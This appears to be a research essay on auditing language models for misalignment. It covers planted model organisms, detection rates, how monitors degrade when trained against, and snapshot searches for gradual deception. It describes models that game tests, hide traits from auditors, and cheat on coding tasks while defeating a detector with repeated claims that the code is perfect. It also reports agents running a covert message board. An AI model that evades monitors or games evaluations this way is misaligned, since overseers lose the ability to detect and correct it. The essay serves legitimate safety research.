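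The planting method still made a large difference to how easily tools could detect the trait. The most realistic method changed some of the data in a developer's original training process instead of adding a stage at the end. Models made this way were almost always the hardest or second hardest to read with two of the four detection tools. The researchers also trained new models on the answers of existing model organisms. An AI tool that interprets internal activity identified the trait 16.3% of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

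Mixing unrelated examples into the training data was a less reliable way to hide a trait. Across eight comparisons with the same tool, it substantially lowered the detection rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

The detection tools also worked best when they could compare a model with a copy from before the misalignment was planted. Ranking completions by perplexity requires a trusted reference model. An auditor of a real model may have no version known to be free of the problem.

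### Which way the mismatches bias the detection rate

Blind audits measure the share of planted misalignment that auditors find, which could be higher or lower than the share of natural misalignment they would find.

| How the planted case differs from a natural one | Likely bias in the measured rate |
|---|---|
| The model repeats its training documents | Too high |
| Training concentrates on one trait in a separate final stage | Too high |
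| The auditor has a clean version for comparison | Too high |
| The model misbehaves openly and doesn't adapt to the audit | Too high |
| The trait hardly ever appears | Too low |
| Researchers trained the model not to confess | Too low for natural cases that would confess, too high for ones that hide better |
| Training damaged the model's other abilities | Either |

The biases can be large in both directions. In the experiment with matched traits, training new models on the answers of old ones cut the detection rate by more than half. For the opposite bias, suppose six of 13 planted traits hardly ever appear, as in the Qwen screening, and an auditor finds none of those six. If the measured detection rate is 40%, the auditor has found 74% of the traits that were really there. So a rate measured on planted traits is not a safe upper or lower limit on the rate for natural ones.

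Researchers can remove some of these biases more easily than others. They can measure how often a trait appears before the audit starts and exclude models that hardly show it, which addresses the main reason a detection rate would be too low. They can also search for leaks they know about. But they can't check whether a planted trait is as diffuse, or as well adapted to audits, as one that arose in ordinary training, because they have no agreed natural cases to compare it with. After the checks they can make, the detection rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

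## Which lessons of fault seeding still hold

A detection rate measured on planted traits is probably too high for natural ones, and nobody knows by how much. That makes fault seeding nearly useless for predicting how many natural traits a test will find. But software testers also use planted faults to find missing tests and to compare testers. Whether each use carries over to AI models depends mostly on whether it requires planted and real faults to be equally easy to detect.

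### Two proposals for carrying the method over

An essay on calibrating alignment evaluations proposes mutation testing for them. Researchers would train models with controlled amounts of a known fault, such as flattery, and count how many of those models an evaluation catches. According to the essay, a 97% pass rate means little without this number. Suppose an evaluation flags 3% of a model's responses and never flags a good one. About 3% of the responses are bad if it catches 99% of bad responses, but 5% are bad if it catches only 60%. This correction is a form of Mills's formula, so it works only if the evaluation catches real bad responses as often as planted ones.

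The essay concedes that mutation testing works in software because "the code cannot watch you test it", whereas a capable model might recognize the calibration too. It answers that researchers are calibrating the evaluation and need not let the model know. This concession is too narrow. GenProg's wrong patches couldn't detect testing either, but the tests still shaped them. A model organism that skipped earlier rounds of testing can also give a misleading detection rate, even if it doesn't know it is being audited.

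Yoav Hollander helped invent coverage-driven verification, which became the standard way to verify chips. Engineers generate a wide range of situations, check how a system behaves in each, and track what they have covered. In *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), on the blog of Foretellix, the company he founded to test self-driving vehicles, he argues that most misalignment seen today resembles a bug because engineers can find it by testing and then fix it, often by improving the specification. His *Spec bugs* (2025) defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". For example, a delivery robot once stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing, because nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

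One of Hollander's examples is an imaginary medical AI that is careful when a doctor is watching and cuts corners otherwise. This looks like deception but comes from its training data, where doctors were mostly present in severe cases, so it learned to be careful around doctors instead of with severe cases. Testers can expose the fault by giving it severe cases with no doctor present. He thinks this kind of testing fails only when a system adapts strategically to the evaluation, for example by recognizing tests and behaving well in them.

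Testers can find many faults that look like concealment, but that doesn't mean they can measure how many there are. An email agent that leaks information only in Portuguese has no strategy for hiding the leak, and a single test in Portuguese would catch it. But a detection rate measured on agents that leak in English would still be wrong for this agent.

### When testers stop finding faults

Hollander gives three explanations for a discovery rate that levels off even though testers keep trying new things:

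- The remaining risk is now acceptable.
- The testing is stuck. Ordinary faults remain that it doesn't reach, or the tests contain some giveaway that the system responds to.
- The system is adapting strategically to the evaluation, perhaps by corrupting the test machinery.

More than one of these can be true. Hollander also warns that ordinary bugs seem to hide as engineers remove the obvious ones. This is expected even of passive faults, because a growing share of those left are hard to find. He recommends removing the ordinary faults first, because that leaves fewer innocent explanations for whatever remains.

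He also proposes searching earlier training snapshots, the copies of a model that developers save as training proceeds. Strategic deception probably has to develop in stages, he argues, and a half-formed deceiver is easier to catch. Testers would restore old snapshots and give each one pairs of new scenarios that differ only in whether anyone seems to be watching. Suppose they run 500 pairs on each snapshot and find these rates of misbehaviour:

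| Snapshot | Apparently watched | Apparently unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 8% | 8% |
| Middle | 2% | 8% |
| Final | 0% | 0% |

The last row fits either a model that has become aligned or one that now recognizes both versions as tests. The gap in the middle row is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, since chance would almost never produce a gap that large with 500 pairs. But later training may have removed the rest of the misbehaviour too.

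In the discussion of *When is misalignment just a bug*, a reader objected that the only distinction that matters to a capable enough adversary is whether it is in a test, and testers can't vary that inside a test. Hollander replied that models can recognize a test from many separate cues, which testers can vary one at a time. He also accepted that the snapshot search requires deception to develop gradually in training, rather than all at once when a finished model reasons about its situation. Early versions must also be unable to recognize the search. During training, o3 mentioned tests increasingly often, which is some evidence of gradual development, though only in noticing tests and not in deception.

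Foretellix's *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* ("V and V" stands for verification and validation) turns the search into a repair method. Developers would go back to the last good snapshot, train onwards with a better fix, test the result under heavy training pressure, and repeat. This depends on knowing which snapshots were good. Hollander mentions that OpenAI's agents had been running a covert message board inside an internal software repository since early May, and that OpenAI wiped it in July without knowing it was there. Anyone labelling snapshots in June could therefore easily have marked a bad one as good.

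### Lessons that survive

An audit that misses a planted trait has a gap, whatever natural misalignment looks like, provided the model actually shows the trait. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted scepticism about AI regulation. On one set of models, the investigator identified it in only 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation, but in 14 of 16 using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. A team that audits only through conversation now knows of a trait it is likely to miss.

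Missed traits can also show how to improve an audit, because an investigator can fail for different reasons:

- It may not use a tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. A version that automatically generated and ran many openings did much better.
- It may let a tool replace its own work. Investigators that read summaries of Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as those without them.
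- It may misread good evidence. One planted behaviour was growing more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators took it for flattery.

Each failure calls for a different remedy, including the one in the saboteur audit, where averaging hid the evidence. But a team that keeps adjusting its tools on the same models will eventually fit the tools to those models, so it needs to hold some models back. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models.

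Auditors should also work blind, and some of the models they examine should be clean. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave an AI auditor samples of a model's answers and asked it to name the hidden trait or conclude that there was none. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor cleared an unaltered Llama model only 8% of the time. It usually reported an invented goal of maximizing user engagement. Under two other prompts, it cleared the same model about half the time. If an audit flags 92% of clean models, a flag can raise the odds that a model has a hidden trait by at most 9%, even if the audit detects every model that has one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a procedure that gets harmful output equally often from safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether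 a model is safe.

False alarms matter more when the trait is rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 as a judge of hidden manipulation. In one category, where half of the cases were manipulative, it caught 99% of them, and 82% of the cases it flagged were manipulative. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 22% of the other cases. At the same error rates, if only 5% of cases were manipulative, about 19% of its flags would be correct, and if only 1% were, about 4% would be correct. Researchers can measure a false alarm rate without planting anything, so it doesn't matter here whether planted traits resemble natural ones. They do have to assume that their comparison models lack the trait, though usually they know only that nobody planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their original model had quirks.

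Researchers should report results by type and strength of fault, because an average depends on which faults they chose to plant. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* tested whether auditors could tell honest machine learning research code from sabotaged code. Given a random example of each, the best AI auditor would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 77% of the time. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that auditors usually caught errors in code or mathematics but rarely caught bad choices of data, prompts or settings, and that omissions were the hardest to catch. Results also depended on who planted the sabotage. When Claude Opus 4.6 had written it, the first suggested fix was right 68% of the time, compared with 42% overall for the best auditor.

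Finally, some tests should stay out of training. As with patches in program repair, only a test that played no part in selecting a model is informative about it afterwards. This holds however planted faults compare with real ones. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that almost every training objective already contains partial indicators of alignment, so developers are always choosing which indicators to hold back. They then need to take care to keep those indicators out of training. After Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning to graders, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that a company relying on safety evaluations needs more reliable processes.

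### A detection curve

A detection curve gives the chance that an audit finds a trait at each strength of the trait. Say that researchers train models to show a trait in 5%, 20% or 50% of their responses. The audit reads 20 responses from each model. An AI judge recognizes the trait in 80% of the responses that show it and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The audit reports a trait if the judge flags at least three responses. These are the results, assuming that the responses are independent:

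| Responses that show the trait | Chance that the audit reports it |
|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.7% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | Over 99% |

Averaging over the three strengths would give 60%, which doesn't describe the result for any of them. The curve shows that this audit is reliable for the strongest version and close to useless for the weakest. If a model passes, the odds that it has the 5% version fall by only about a tenth. The curve also helps the team decide what to change. Checking 200 responses and requiring ten flags would catch the 5% version about 75% of the time and still wrongly fail fewer than 1% of clean models.

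Researchers would have to measure these chances by auditing many real model organisms. If an audit catches 10 of 14 models at one strength, the measured rate is 71%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 92%.

Detecting very weak traits takes far larger samples. Kaur calculates that 299 independent prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a model that fails 1% of the time. For rarer failures, even a perfect result does little to narrow down the failure rate. If a model passes 520 prompts, the odds that it fails once in 1,000 prompts rather than once in 2,000 fall by only 23%.

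The curve for planted traits doesn't give the chance that an audit will catch a natural trait, even one that appears just as often. Suppose the planted and natural versions of a trait each appear in 20% of responses, but the natural version is less blatant, so the judge recognizes it in only 20% of the responses that show it. The chance that the audit reports it is then about 10%, compared with 71% for the planted version. Frequency also depends on the prompts. A trait that appears in half of a model's coding work but never in ordinary conversation won't appear in an audit that consists only of ordinary conversation.

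*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how to use such a curve. Its audit looks for kinds of question on which a language model makes more mistakes, and found none on samples from two public benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues then simulated data with a planted pattern, using the same sample sizes and reporting rules. For one benchmark, when the planted pattern raised the error rate by 5, 10 or 15 percentage points, the audit confirmed it 1.0%, 3.7% and 9.7% of the time, respectively. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 or 37 points. They therefore concluded that their benchmark results could not rule out moderate differences in error rates.

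A detection curve for planted differences in error rates carries over to real differences better than a curve for planted misalignment would carry over to real misalignment. A ten-point difference in error rates is about as hard to find whether or not somebody planted it, as long as the samples and groups are similar. Misalignment has no single measure of strength for which this is true.

### Lessons that fail without further evidence

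Testers can use planted traits to estimate how much misalignment remains only if they know how much easier or harder planted traits are to detect than natural ones. Estimates made without planting can also depend on an assumption about detection. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) sets a limit on how common an undiscovered type of failure could be by assuming that its search finds every new type that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Suppose the sample contains 100,000 responses and there are at most ten new types. A type that occurs once in 5,000 responses would turn up 20 times on average. The chance that any of ten such types would turn up fewer than ten times is about 5%, so the researchers could be fairly confident that they had missed nothing that common.

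If the search detects a type only after 100 occurrences, the limit rises to about one in 780. If it never detects a type, it sets no limit for that type. Researchers could plant failures to check the assumption of ten occurrences, but a good result would support it only for failures like the ones they planted.

A high score on planted traits doesn't justify confidence in a release either. Suppose 10% of models like this one are misaligned, and an audit catches 90% of planted cases and clears 90% of aligned models. If it also catches 90% of natural cases, a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being misaligned. If it catches only 20% of natural cases, the chance is 9%, barely below the 10% before the audit. *When can we trust model evaluations?* identifies "no evaluation gaming" as the key assumption behind simply observing how a model behaves on a set of prompts, and a score on models that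 weren't trained to game evaluations can't confirm that assumption.

The third lesson that fails is that an audit that catches simple cases will also catch subtle ones. Software researchers could at least check coupling against real bugs, but nobody can yet do the same for misalignment. *AuditBench* shows that success on easy cases may not carry over even to harder planted ones. On the easiest models, tools that work on a model's internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger concealment training, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built with only one kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

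Hollander's advice to remove ordinary faults first doesn't depend on this lesson. Removing them makes the remaining evidence easier to interpret, even if the same tests could never catch a strategic deceiver.

### Training against one method and testing with the others

A commenter on the review of training against monitors proposed an experiment that would supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers would choose several methods of detecting misalignment in the *AuditBench* models and train the models against one of those methods. They would then measure how much less often the models misbehave, and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

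Planting traits could also let researchers estimate the repair share, because they know what they planted and can test for it directly. Suppose the chosen method catches 40 models, and training continues until the method no longer flags any of them. If prompts designed to bring out each planted trait then show that 10 of the 40 have lost it, the repair share is 0.25.

Suppose that a second method, kept out of training, used to catch 80% of these models. After training, it catches 12 of the 30 that still have their traits, or 40%. Researchers who didn't know what was planted would see only the 12 flagged models. If they assumed that the method still caught 80%, they would conclude that 15 models were still misaligned and that the repair share was about 0.63. In MacDermott's example, training does better than filtering when the repair share is above about 0.49, so they would favour training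 even though the true repair share favours filtering. The experiment therefore has to measure both the repair share and the method's catch rate after training.

A trait may become rarer without disappearing, so the researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as repaired. They might require that a model show the trait no more often than the original Llama model does. They would also need a group of models that get the same training without the penalty, in case the traits fade anyway. And they should include prompts that resemble the data used to plant each trait. Otherwise they could mistake conditional misalignment for repair, and the estimate would be too high.

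The repair share would still be measured on planted traits. Developers couldn't simply apply it to traits that arose naturally, because a trait added in a short final stage of training may be easier to remove than one that developed throughout. But a low repair share would be a useful warning, since it would show that this kind of training can hide traits from a detection method without removing them.

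In *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research ran something close to the second half of the experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on coding problems where it could cheat by writing in the expected answer. In each run, one detector scored how suspicious the model's work looked, and higher scores reduced the reward. The detectors were a weak and a strong language model, each used with and without access to the written reasoning, and two probes. The researchers then checked how each detector's performance had changed.

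A model evades a detector when its cheating looks less suspicious than before, and degrades it when cheating and honest work become harder to tell apart. If the typical score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for cheating and from 0.3 to 0.1 for honest work, a threshold of 0.6 no longer catches typical cheating, but a threshold of 0.3 would. Evasion seemed to spread to the other detectors more readily than degradation did. Developers with labelled examples may therefore be able to rescue some detectors by setting new thresholds after training.

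Training against a probe made all of the language-model detectors worse at separating cheating from honest work, and training against the weak language model made the probes worse. Training against the strong language model made most of the other detectors better. In one run against the weak model, Qwen learned to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which completely defeated the weak detector. The strong detector still rated the cheating as suspicious, but it also rated honest work as more suspicious than before, so its chance of rating a random cheat above a random honest answer fell from 99.6% to 81.0%.

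The probes ran Qwen's text through a frozen copy of the original model, so they got worse because the text had changed, not because Qwen had rearranged its internal activity. This makes it more striking that the decline spread from one detector to another, since nobody had trained on anything like a probe in those runs. But the experiment used one small model in one environment with few runs of each kind, and many of the measured effects are very uncertain. The experiment provides decent evidence that a detector kept out of training can still get worse, but weak evidence about which pairs of detectors are safe to use together.

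The Qwen experiment also doesn't give a repair share, because Qwen had no planted trait to remove. It learned to cheat during the same training that penalized looking suspicious. The *AuditBench* models would provide a planted trait to start from.

The detectors that got worse tended to do so gradually, so developers who check them several times during training are more likely to notice than those who check only at the end. But if they change the training whenever a check looks bad, the detector is no longer really separate from training.
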